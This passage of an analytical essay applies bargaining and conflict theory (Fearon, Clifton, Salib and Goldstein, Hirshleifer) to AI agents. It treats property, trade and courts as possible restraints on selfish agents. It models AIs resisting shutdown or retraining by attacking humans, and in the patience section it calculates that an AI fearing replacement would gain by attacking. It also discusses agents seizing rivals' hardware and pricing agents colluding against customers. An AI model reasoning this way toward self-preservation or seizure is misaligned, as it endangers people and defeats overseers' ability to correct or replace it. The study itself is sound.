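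Agents that only want resources for themselves should be less prone to this, because they have no reason to refuse a payment worth as much to them as the building. Agents bargaining for human owners could inherit their owners' attachment to sacred places. Goldstein mentions another issue that looks indivisible, whether an AI should have an off-switch, but he thinks the difficulty there is that any settlement would change who is stronger.

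All three solutions depend on promises. An agent that took money to leave can come back, an agent that lost the draw can fight, and an agent whose turn has ended can refuse to give up the prize. Powell therefore argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. A deal that both sides prefer to fighting exists even for something indivisible, such as a throne, but they can't trust each other to keep it.

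### How agents can still miss the deal

A bargaining range is only a set of deals that would leave both agents better off. They still have to find one of those deals and keep to it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the series that includes the post quoted earlier on when AGIs would fight, trace the failures to four causes:

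- **Private information.** One agent knows something about its strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and it has a reason to keep this hidden. The other may gamble on a tough demand and find out too late that its rival was willing to fight.
- **Inability to commit.** Both agents prefer a deal to fighting, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, like the loser of the coin toss.
- **Miscoordination.** There are several good deals and the agents hold out for different ones. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8, A might bind itself to take no less than 0.75 while B binds itself to give up no more than 0.65. Each demand is reasonable by itself, but together they lead to a fight.
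- **Conflict-prone preferences.** Spite, a refusal to forgive and a taste for risk all reduce the number of deals that an agent prefers to fighting.

Clifton argues that this list is nearly complete for agents that maximise expected utility. Suppose such agents have no secrets from each other, can bind themselves to cooperate if the others do, and can draw lots. According to a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues, they can then reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, and can do so in *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. So if a game has no peaceful equilibrium, the agents must lack at least one of those three things. If a peaceful equilibrium exists, agents may still miss it through miscoordination, because they guess wrongly about each other's strategies. Clifton admits a few exceptions that he considers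 implausible, such as agents that all settle for the same bad equilibrium when a better one is available.

Fearon gives three explanations for why parties fight when a better deal exists: private information that they have reason to misrepresent, inability to commit, and indivisible prizes. He finds the last much less convincing than the other two. Clifton adds miscoordination, which Fearon left out because he assumed that the parties would find an efficient equilibrium if there was one. According to Powell, Fearon later suggested coordination problems as another explanation, but Powell thought it weak without a theory of why the parties would end up in the worse equilibrium. Clifton's miscoordination is somewhat different, since agents that guess wrongly about each other may not be in equilibrium at all.

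Fearon's list doesn't include conflict-prone preferences because he assumes that the parties don't enjoy fighting for its own sake and aren't risk-seeking. Those assumptions are reasonable for isolating the causes of war between rational states, but developers could build AI agents with preferences that few heads of state have had.

The two lists also differ on indivisible prizes. Clifton discusses a holy site that two countries could allocate by lottery, and he puts it under inability to commit because the loser might not accept the result. In a footnote he says that if rational agents fight because a prize is indivisible, the conflict isn't inefficient for them. His appendix has a separate entry for agents that can't draw lots at all. These treatments are compatible because they cover agents with different options. The problem is commitment when agents can hold a draw but can't make the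 loser honour it. If they can't hold a draw or pay each other, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting.

We can't tell from either list how often deals will fail. *Rationalist Explanations for War* concedes that private information and the lack of an authority to enforce agreements are constant features of international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two AI agents could hide their strength from each other in every dispute and still settle nearly all of them.

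## When trading pays more than taking

So far the agents have only divided things that already exist. They can also make things and trade them. This gives them another reason to avoid a fight, because an agent that destroys its neighbour loses whatever the neighbour would have sold it.

### Comparative advantage

A very capable agent usually has something to gain by buying from a weaker one, even one that is worse at every task. The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why. Suppose A and B each work ten hours a day writing programs and reports, and A is faster at both.

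| Agent | Programs in an hour | Reports in an hour | Alone, with five hours on each | After trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 30 programs, 30 reports | 36 programs, 32 reports |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 programs, 15 reports | 6 programs, 16 reports |

A writes reports twice as fast as B, but it gives up one program for each report, while B gives up only a third of a program. If B spends the whole day on reports, it writes 30. A can then spend seven hours on programs and three on reports, writing 42 programs and 18 reports. If A gives B 6 programs for 14 reports, both end the day with more programs and more reports than they would have had alone.

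The agents gain from trading only because they give up different numbers of programs to write a report. If B could write 3 programs or 3 reports in an hour, each agent would give up one program per report, and they would have no reason to trade.

Peter Salib, a law professor who wrote "AI Rights for Human Safety" with Goldstein, gives a human example in another AXRP interview, Filan's *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. Alice is the world's best tax lawyer and bills $2,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty would need an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $1,000.

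### What the theorem leaves out

An agent can gain from trade and still not earn enough to survive. After trading, B has 6 programs and 16 reports a day. If its electricity and hardware cost the equivalent of 7 programs and 18 reports a day, it must shut down, even though it is better off than it was working alone. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, but not whether the pay will be enough to live on. When Filan raised this worry, Salib agreed that a huge oversupply of labour could push wages almost to zero, "and everybody dies".

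*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues, more hopefully, that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and will control the wealth that AIs create, though it concedes that higher wages aren't guaranteed. Owning that wealth would help people whose wages no longer cover their food, but only if the AIs respect their ownership.

The theorem assumes such respect. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo compares trade with self-sufficiency, which makes sense only if both parties can choose to be left alone. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to give the Portuguese the work they did relatively best, but whether they gained would depend on what he wanted for them.

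In the example, trade gives A 6 more programs and 2 more reports a day than it would make alone. If A instead seized B's hardware and ran a copy of itself there, it would gain 30 of each a day. Trading is better for A only if A would lose more than the difference by seizing the hardware, which is 24 programs and 28 reports for every day it kept the hardware. A commenter on *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* makes the related objection that an AI, unlike a person, isn't a trading partner of fixed size.

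*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, to argue against relying on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. The law doesn't imply that horses will stay out of the glue factory once cars arrive. It also doesn't imply that Europeans would do better by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because their labor "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if Earth could turn its sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

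The post quoting Yudkowsky disagrees with him on a narrow point. It argues that horses aren't a counterexample to the theory, which doesn't apply to them because they never chose to trade with their owners. It also says Europe could have become richer through peaceful trade, though perhaps richer still by taking the land. Yudkowsky's practical conclusion therefore changes little.

Some people doubt that the strong simply take what they can. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks it is broadly wrong to say that we don't trade with ants because we can take anything they have, a common reply to hopes of trading with advanced AI. Salib's example is Guatemala. He says the United States could seize its natural resources without serious military obstacles, but this would cost something, and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. The example shows that a large gap in strength needn't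 lead to conquest, but it is harder to tell how much of the restraint comes from the cost of conquest, as Salib believes, and how much from American opinion or the likely reaction of other countries.

Salib also emphasises that humans and AIs can trade repeatedly. Each day, they could either fight or sign small contracts, such as one exchanging processor time for a cure for one kind of cancer. Since they can fight only once but can keep trading, the gains from trade can grow without limit.

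This is a good argument if a war would leave the winner with little. But B's hardware would also produce something for A every day after A seized it. If A lost 240 programs by fighting, the extra 24 a day would make up for them in ten days, even ignoring the reports. A longer future can therefore make taking more attractive. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) similarly concludes that agents that care more about the future may be more willing to fight, because fighting can change the balance of strength for years.

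Trade is more likely if the weaker agent does something that the stronger one would rather not spend time on. Salib imagines an AI that loves finding prime numbers. It could use its next processor to keep the server room clean, but it would rather hire a human to sweep and use the processor to find primes. The better it gets at finding primes, the more it loses by sweeping. Filan objected that the servers might be so delicate that explaining which broom can touch which part would take longer than doing the job. Salib accepted that obstacles like this can prevent trade. The example also leaves out what the sweeper consumes. If the land and energy that feed a person could run a sweeping machine with some power left over for primes, the AI would do better to take them.

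### A formal comparison of trade and seizure

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent choosing whether to take resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent's resources determine what it can do in each region, and its utility is the sum of how much it values each region's final state. If it is indifferent to a region, it has no reason to act there except to get resources for use elsewhere.

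Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from region *i*, and let *v* be what it can get from those regions by using resources from *i*. Assume that collecting these resources eventually returns at least as much as it uses up, as solar panels return the energy it took to build them. If the agent is indifferent to *i* and *v* is greater than *u*, every optimal plan takes resources from *i*.

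The agent may do the same even if it cares about region *i*. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of *i* can make to the agent's utility. The agent will take resources from *i* whenever *v* is greater than *u* + Δ. If *u* is 100, *v* is 130 and Δ is 20, the agent can lose at most 20 in region *i*, and it gains 30 elsewhere. If Δ were 40, the theorem would not determine whether the agent takes the resources.

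Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which destroys the bit's value, and use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns all the bits, or all but one, as long as other regions have enough 0s left to flip. In a region it does care about, it sets some bits to 1 and burns others, leaving at most one 0. People living in either kind of region who wanted some other pattern of bits would be disappointed.

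In this model, trade is one way to get resources from a region. The agent trades with the people there only as long as it gains more than it would by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer earlier writers who expected the benefits of trade to make powerful AIs behave ethically. They agree that an AI will trade if trading is the easiest way to get what it wants, and they think it is reasonable to assume that trading is easiest unless the AI is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They give a similar answer to the suggestion that AIs will ignore Earth because space has so much more energy. An AI could take both, so it would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded.

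The model is less informative about a competitive world because it contains one optimising agent and represents others only through that agent's predictions about the results of its actions. It doesn't derive how rivals would arm or form alliances in response. For agents that want resources for themselves, the theorems also come close to proving what we assumed at the start, that these agents want more. In a later formal treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but cautions that this might not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

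### Armed peace

An agent that expects its neighbour to take whatever it can will spend some of its resources on weapons and defences, which gives the neighbour reason to do the same. Jack Hirshleifer published an early version of the standard economic model of this problem in 1988, and Stergios Skaperdas helped develop it.

A and B each have 100 units of resources. A unit can produce one unit of goods or one unit of arms. All the goods go into a common pool, and each agent's share of the pool equals its share of the arms. If A arms with *g* units and B with *h*, the pool holds 200 − *g* − *h*, and A gets

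*g*/(*g* + *h*) × (200 − *g* − *h*) = 200*g*/(*g* + *h*) − *g*.

Suppose B arms with 50 units. One more unit of arms then adds about 200 × 50/(*g* + 50)² to the first term on the right and takes away one unit from A. A does best where this gain and loss are equal, so (*g* + 50)² = 10,000 and *g* = 50. B faces the same calculation, so 50 each is an equilibrium. The pool then holds 100 and each agent ends with 50, whereas each would produce and keep 100 if property were secure.

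Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that risk-neutral agents expect the same payoff whether they fight for the whole pool or divide it peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning. The peaceful division is an *armed peace*, in which nobody fights but agents still spend resources on weapons and defences to maintain their bargaining positions.

Both agents would be better off if they cut their arms to 10, since each would then get 90. But if B cut its arms to 10, A could arm with about 35 and get about 121, leaving B with 35. Without a way to enforce a promise to disarm, neither can safely go first.

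The agents arm more when an advantage in arms is worth more. The model represents that worth with a number *m*, often called decisiveness. A's share of the pool becomes *g*ᵐ/(*g*ᵐ + *h*ᵐ), and in equilibrium each agent arms with 100*m*/(1 + *m*) and ends with 100/(1 + *m*).

| Decisiveness *m* | Share won with twice the rival's arms | Each agent's arms | What each agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
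| 0.25 | 54% | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 50 |

Nobody knows what *m* would be for AI agents. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates even for human conflict. The simple model also assumes that the same arms are used for attack and defence. If an agent could protect its data centre cheaply without threatening anyone else's, there might be much less waste.

Insecure property can even benefit the less productive agent. Suppose A makes four units of goods from each unit it puts into production, while B still makes one, and *m* is 1. A now gives up four units of goods for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms with about 42 units and B arms with about 83. B gets two thirds of the pool and ends with about 167, compared with 100 if property were secure. A ends with about 83 instead of 400. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*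 (Skaperdas, 1992) similarly finds that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production.

B would therefore oppose secure property unless A gave it at least 67 units in return. A could easily spare this much, but B would have to trust A to keep giving it after B disarmed. The example also assumes that A is no better than B at making or using weapons, which may not be true if A is simply the cleverer agent.

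Arming can also cost more than the fight it prevents. In the version of the model with a fixed prize, two agents competing for a data centre worth 1 would each spend 0.25 on arms when *m* is 1. If they then split the building evenly without a fight, each gets 0.5, or 0.25 after paying for the arms. Settling, as the argument for peace predicts they will, avoids a fight that would have destroyed a fifth of the building, but they have already spent the equivalent of half the building's value on arms.

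### Wasteful competition

In another exchange with Barnett, about how people would use AI, Wei Dai suggested that a future civilisation might use up much of what the universe offers in wasteful competition, leaving little or nothing to consume. He had in mind military conflict, costly signalling, and races that waste resources and create unnecessary risks. Barnett thought this possible but unlikely. He replied that competition has not destroyed nearly all resources in the past, and may even have increased total consumption by encouraging innovation. He suspected that they really disagreed about how much the future will resemble the past.

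The arms model shows how Wei Dai's worry could come true without a war. If ten agents with 100 units each contest a single pool, and *m* is 1, each puts 90 units into arms and ends with 10. With a hundred agents, each ends with 1. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, agents can reduce the waste by forming groups, though the members then have to divide the winnings.

Barnett's reply is partly about a different kind of competition. Firms usually innovate to win customers under laws that stop them from seizing each other's factories, while the arms model describes what happens without such laws. But the peacetime spending of states gives some reason to doubt the model's worst numbers. States have no higher authority to protect them from one another, yet most spend far less than half their output on arms in peacetime. Either an advantage in arms is worth much less to them than in the model when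 *m* is 1, or something else limits what they try to take from one another.

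## How property, contract and courts can arise among selfish agents

In the arms model, each agent takes whatever its weapons allow, but most states take much less than that from their neighbours. Rules may be part of the reason. Some rules can hold without a government to enforce them or decent people to follow them, because nobody gains by breaking them.

### Ownership as a convention

The biologist John Maynard Smith gives a simple model of such a rule, the hawk–dove game, in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982). Suppose two agents meet over a block of processors worth 4. Each can play hawk, fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or dove, backing down if the other attacks. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10 through damage, so each expects −3. Two doves share the block.

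| An agent that plays | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

An agent does best by playing the opposite of what everyone else plays, so the population settles at the mix where hawks and doves do equally well. If a fraction *p* play hawk, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.4. With 40% playing hawk, 16% of meetings end in a fight (0.4 × 0.4), and the average payoff is 1.2.

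Now suppose the agents can see which of them had the block first, and everyone follows the rule "the holder keeps it". Holders fight if challenged and newcomers back down, so there are no fights. An agent that is the holder half the time gets 4 in those meetings and 0 in the others, for an average of 2. A newcomer that broke the rule would have to fight the holder and would expect −3 instead of 0, so it has reason to back down even if it doesn't believe the holder deserves the block.

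The opposite rule, "the newcomer takes it", would be just as stable in this game and would also give an average of 2. It would be a terrible basis for an economy because few agents would build anything that the next arrival could take, but the game doesn't include building things.

The convention depends on fights doing more damage than the prize is worth. If the block were worth 12 and the damage were still 10, a newcomer would expect (12 − 10)/2 = 1 from attacking, which is better than leaving with nothing.

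The convention can also leave agents that own little worse off. An agent that is the holder in only a tenth of its meetings averages 0.4, compared with 1.2 if there were no convention. It can't do better by breaking the convention alone, but it would have good reason to join others in overthrowing it.

The agents must also agree on who the holder is. Nick Davies found in 1978 that when two speckled wood butterflies met in a patch of sunlight, the resident won after a brief flight. When he arranged for two males to treat the same patch as their own, the contest lasted about ten times as long. Later research suggests that residents may win because they are warmer or more aggressive, rather than because the butterflies follow a convention. Two AI agents with valid passwords to the same machines could similarly disagree about which of them is the holder.

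### Honest dealing between agents that meet again

Trade needs more than ownership, because one side usually has to pay or deliver first. Suppose two agents trade every week. If both are honest, each gets 3. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If both cheat, trade breaks down and each gets 1. In any single week, an agent gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

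Two agents that expect to meet again can each deal honestly until the other cheats, and then refuse to trust it again. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's. This weight reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that the two will meet again next week.

1. Staying honest is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
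3. Honesty is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ must be 0.5 or more.

So a patient agent will stay honest, even if it doesn't care what happens to its partner, if there is always at least an even chance of another week's trade. But if both agents know which week will be the last, neither has a reason to be honest in that week. That removes the reason to be honest in the week before, and so on back to the first.

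Victims must also be able to find out who cheated them. If they do so with probability *q*, δ has to be at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.5 when discovery is certain and about 0.91 when *q* is 10%. For an AI agent that can open a new account after every fraud, *q* is close to zero. But software can keep a complete record of every transaction, which few human merchants have had.

There is some evidence that selfish programs cooperate when they interact repeatedly. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing agents have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in experiments and in real markets. This cooperation harms their customers, who pay more. It is unclear whether the threat of a price war is what stops the programs from undercutting each other, since some of the research suggests that they get stuck at high prices because they explore too few alternatives.

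### Three societies that did without a state

Groups of people have sometimes maintained property, contracts and courts with little or no help from a government. The economist John Umbeck studied one such group, the miners of the California gold rush, in *Might Makes Rights* (1981). Soon after gold was discovered there in January 1848, the American military governor abolished the Mexican mining law and put nothing in its place. Many of his soldiers deserted to dig for gold. The miners met in their camps and agreed how large a claim could be and how often a man had to work it to keep it. They defended one another's claims against intruders.

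Umbeck argues that these agreements rested on force. Most miners had guns, which made them about equally dangerous, and none would accept less land than he could expect to take and hold by fighting. This would explain why claims were smaller where the ground was richer, since more rivals would fight for it. The rules lasted long enough for California to recognise them in 1851 and Congress in 1866. But the rules gave much less protection to people whom other miners could overpower. Miners drove many Mexicans, Chileans and Chinese off their claims, and settlers killed thousands of Native Californians.

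Avner Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) describes an order based on reputation. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribi traders, sent goods across the Mediterranean to agents who could easily have cheated them. Greif concludes from letters found in a Cairo synagogue that an agent who cheated one trader lost the business of them all. This threat was much stronger than that of losing one trader's business, which might not matter to an agent he rarely employed. In 1055, an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement, and traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

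This could work only among people who knew one another and exchanged news. Greif says the traders left the business in the twelfth century for political reasons, not because cheating broke the system. Historians disagree about how much the boycotts mattered. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the traders also used ordinary courts and that there is little evidence of boycotts by the whole group. Greif has defended his reading of the letters.

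Medieval Iceland had courts but no police. In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), the economist David Friedman explains that a man who won a lawsuit had to collect the damages himself. If the loser refused to pay, the court could declare him an outlaw, and then anyone could kill him without penalty. A victim too weak to enforce a claim could transfer it to somebody stronger.

The system lasted for about three centuries. By the thirteenth century, a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and were fighting each other, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. Friedman estimates that even in those last violent decades, the rate of killing was about the same as the American murder rate when he was writing.

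In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer works out when an order like this is stable. He defines anarchy as a system in which agents seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He finds that it lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone keeps enough income to survive.

The first condition concerns decisiveness, which is *m* in the arms model. Suppose A starts with twice B's resources, both spend the same fraction on arms, and their arms determine how they divide the resources in the next round. If *m* is 0.5, A's lead shrinks from 2 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, then 1.2 to 1, and the two end up nearly equal. If *m* is 2, the lead grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, so A soon holds almost all the resources.

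Iceland's chieftaincies ended up in a few hands, much as they would if *m* were high, though chieftains also bought and inherited them. AI agents might be more prone to this concentration of power than chieftains were, because an agent that captures a rival's hardware can run copies of itself there instead of relying on the loyalty of those it conquered. But *m* could still be low if defending a computer takes far fewer resources than breaking into it.

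### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

The gold miners made their own rules, but a legislature could also give AIs a place in an existing legal system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose this to prevent a war between AIs and humans. They consider AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners' goals.

Companies currently own AIs, and a company can do better by switching off or retraining an AI whose goals aren't quite what the company wants. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the police and the courts would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a *prisoner's dilemma* in which each side can attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

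| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gives each side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so both attack. The numbers are only illustrative, but they are based on the assumptions that attacking has an advantage over defending and that a fight between two attackers destroys the most.

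Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off. Giving them only a right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Humans would still exploit the AIs, though less harshly. The AIs would get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by fighting back, and humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could no longer give the AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. Humans would also give something up every day by honoring the right, so the AIs would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

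Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein give an ordinary sale the same payoffs as the weekly trade above. If a court makes a cheater pay damages and costs, cheating an honest partner brings 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from an honest deal. Strangers can then trade even if they will never meet again.

A contract not to attack would be worthless, since after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract to exchange some processor time for a vaccine. For such contracts to be worth making, an AI would also need the right to own property, or others could confiscate its earnings. And it would need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, or others could threaten it into accepting bad terms. So the proposal is to give AIs three rights together, all of which corporations already have: to make contracts,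 hold property and sue for injury.

Each round of trade gives each side 3, and trade can continue until somebody attacks. After 1,667 rounds each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack at the start.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some other rights. AIs that were free to improve or copy themselves could quickly become much stronger, and a right to privacy would make it harder for humans to judge how strong they were. The law could also let an AI keep its rights only if it didn't use its wealth to become more dangerous.

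Salib and Goldstein admit that their plan fails if an AI is so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing. It also fails if humans no longer do anything worth paying for, or if humans use up energy that the AI would rather have for itself. An AI might also use its rights to grow until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk partly because, in their model, war would happen anyway if AIs had no rights. That is a good reason only if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that it might be a different game.

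### Patience, trust and the number of players

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that an agent values trade in the distant future as much as trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean more rounds were needed. But if later rounds count for less, even endless trade has a limited value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

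With one round a day, an agent would have to value trade a year from now at about 80% of its value today for trading to beat attacking. An AI that saw a 25% chance each year of its developer replacing it would therefore do better to attack, no matter how long the trade might otherwise last. The threshold depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If each round were worth 30, it would fall to about 11%.

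Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, peace isn't guaranteed. An agent that expects an attack still does better to attack first, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein point out that their final game is a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to do the same. How sure it has to be depends on the value of trade:

| Total value of trade to each side | How likely the other side must be to cooperate |
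|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

They argue that law can help here by making each side more predictable. A law giving AIs these rights would be a sign that humans understood the benefits of trade and intended to keep trading.

If peace is so valuable, the rules may appear without legislation. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) argues that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most of their disputes by informal norms and pay little attention to the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that an economy with AIs would be large and complex, with many dealings between strangers, and that few judges would ignore written law just because they saw the benefits of trade. When Filan suggested that reputation might be enough, Salib answered that reputation in today's economy builds on law. By default, the law would treat a developer that emptied its AI's digital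 wallet as taking its own money.

A reader objected to Goldstein's paper on war that neither humans nor AIs are a unified side, and the objection applies here too. Salib and Goldstein accept that their two players are a simplification, though they think the first AGI might well act as one player if all its copies share the same goals and can coordinate. But they also point out that a company switching off an AI gets most of the benefit, while the AI might retaliate against everyone. One reckless company could therefore start a war that nearly everyone else had good reason to avoid, and a model that treats humans as one player can't represent this conflict of interest.

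The payoffs may also differ between pairs of players. If a company and an AI depended on each other so much that either would gain only 2,500 from a surprise attack, leaving each other alone would be worth more, and peace would be possible without any new rights. If only the company were that dependent, the AI would still gain 5,000 by attacking, and the company would have to expect an attack.

For a dispute between two AIs, the model is most useful for explaining what a court does. It assumes that a neutral court exists and that the people responsible for enforcing its orders will do so.

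### Guarding against the enforcers

Byrnes thinks it would be much harder to find such people, or such AIs, in a society of selfish agents. In an exchange with Barnett, he argued that nearly everyone has an innate desire to look good to people they respect. They follow their culture's norms without working out whether doing so benefits them, and they will punish someone who breaks those norms even when it leaves them somewhat worse off. Perhaps 1% of people don't care about norms, and because the other 99% do, it is comparatively easy to have honest judges, police officers, soldiers and tax inspectors. If 99% of people were ruthless, any of these might take a large enough bribe.

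Byrnes therefore prefers to talk about rules backed by force, and to ask who has the weapons and the money. The rules would have to hold against the enforcers too, and against any coalition large enough to replace them. Cryptocurrency designers already treat everybody as a potential thief, but Byrnes thinks this approach would be harder in the physical world, where people have vulnerable bodies and can't see everything that happens. He accepts that ruthless agents can cooperate when the incentives are right, but thinks people who expect law to restrain AIs haven't been paranoid enough about how to create those incentives.

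Economists have studied a small part of this problem. Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) that a state could pay its enforcers more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they had something to lose by taking bribes. Suppose a selfish judge earns 1 unit a month more than it could in any other job, values each month's pay at 0.9 times the previous month's, and has a 50% chance of losing the job if it takes a bribe. Its future extra pay is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 units, so it will refuse any bribe smaller than the 4.5 units it would lose on average by taking one.

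Such a judge could handle small commercial disputes, but not one in which a party would pay a bribe of 100 to win. Paying the judge more would help, but the parties would then spend more of what they were trying to protect. Somebody also has to catch corrupt judges, and a selfish inspector can be bribed too. Iceland's system avoided part of the problem by leaving enforcement to the winner and everybody else, so there was no police force to bribe. But a verdict there did little against a family too strong for anyone else to fight.

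Barnett replied that people came to respect property and contracts because doing so was useful, and he expects the same of AIs. If fraud reliably worked, people would copy it until it became normal, and society would then have to change its rules so that people again did better by being honest. His example is students cheating with ChatGPT, which spread because it worked. Schools could respond by having students work in supervised classrooms without AI.

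Byrnes answered that stealing doesn't occur to him, so he never weighs its costs and benefits. He thinks most people have little idea how many profitable crimes exist, because they never seriously look for them. The ChatGPT example partly supports both Barnett and Byrnes. It shows that many people will break a rule when they can get away with it, as Barnett says. But the teachers who have to stop the cheating mostly care about honest work, and Byrnes worries about a society without such people.

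Another participant in the exchange suggested that companies and states are already about as ruthless as future AIs would be, and that institutions keep them mostly under control. Byrnes wasn't reassured, because companies capture their regulators, lobby for favourable laws and conceal the harm their products do, and states still go to war. He also argued that companies and states are run by humans, who need clean air like everybody else, and that AIs could copy themselves and coordinate far more closely than any company's staff.

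Another weakness of the comparison with companies is that the judges and police who restrain companies are people, not other companies. States are a closer match because no higher authority governs them. They trade and keep many of their treaties, but most also have an army.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as subjects, users, makers and enforcers of law. An agent doing market research for a start-up might sign a contract to buy data, and would have reason to sue if the data never arrived. It can't sue today because the law doesn't recognise it as a person, though it might hire a human to help.

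Kolt contrasts two classic accounts of why people obey the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes advised looking at law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about penalties and benefits. H. L. A. Hart thought that a working legal system needs people who treat its rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. The selfish agents in this debate are Holmes's bad men. Byrnes argues that human law works because most people are closer to Hart's description.

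Kolt doubts that penalties alone will control advanced AI agents. Developers may not want to build agents that can lose their assets. Human enforcers may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat of being disabled would deter it. An agent that accepted the law in the way Hart describes would be safer, but nobody knows yet whether one can be built.

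AI agents may also help write the rules that bind them. Kolt warns that an agent drafting cryptocurrency regulations could make them more lenient for its own transactions. Anthropic already credits several Claude models as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt also expects most agents to run on a few underlying models, so the agent that drafts a law and the agent that applies it in court may share biases.

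Selfishness would make it harder to find an impartial judge. If an agent counts every copy of its weights as "me", a judge running on those weights has a stake in the agent's case. Two such agents built on different models would need a judge built on a third model, and that judge would have to expect no future favours from either.

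## Irrationality, miscalibrated beliefs and hidden information

Courts and conventions help only agents that would rather settle than fight, and each agent's preference depends on its own estimate of who would win. These estimates can lead to a fight in three different ways, which people often confuse.

An agent may reason badly, for example by refusing a deal that it believes is better than fighting. It may also reason carefully from a poor sample. An agent that has practised only against weak opponents could believe it will win 90% of its fights, then lose most of the real ones. Such an agent is *miscalibrated*, meaning that the probabilities it gives don't match how often things happen. Even an agent whose estimates are right on average may not know what its rival is hiding, just as a skilled poker player can't see an opponent's cards.

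More capable agents should reason better, and practice against many kinds of opponent should improve their calibration. But an agent can't learn what its rival is hiding through intelligence alone, and a cleverer rival may be better at hiding it.

### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The usual name for the dangerous kind of disagreement is *mutual optimism*, in which the parties' beliefs about their own chances of winning add up to more than one. It removes every possible deal if it is large enough compared with the cost of fighting:

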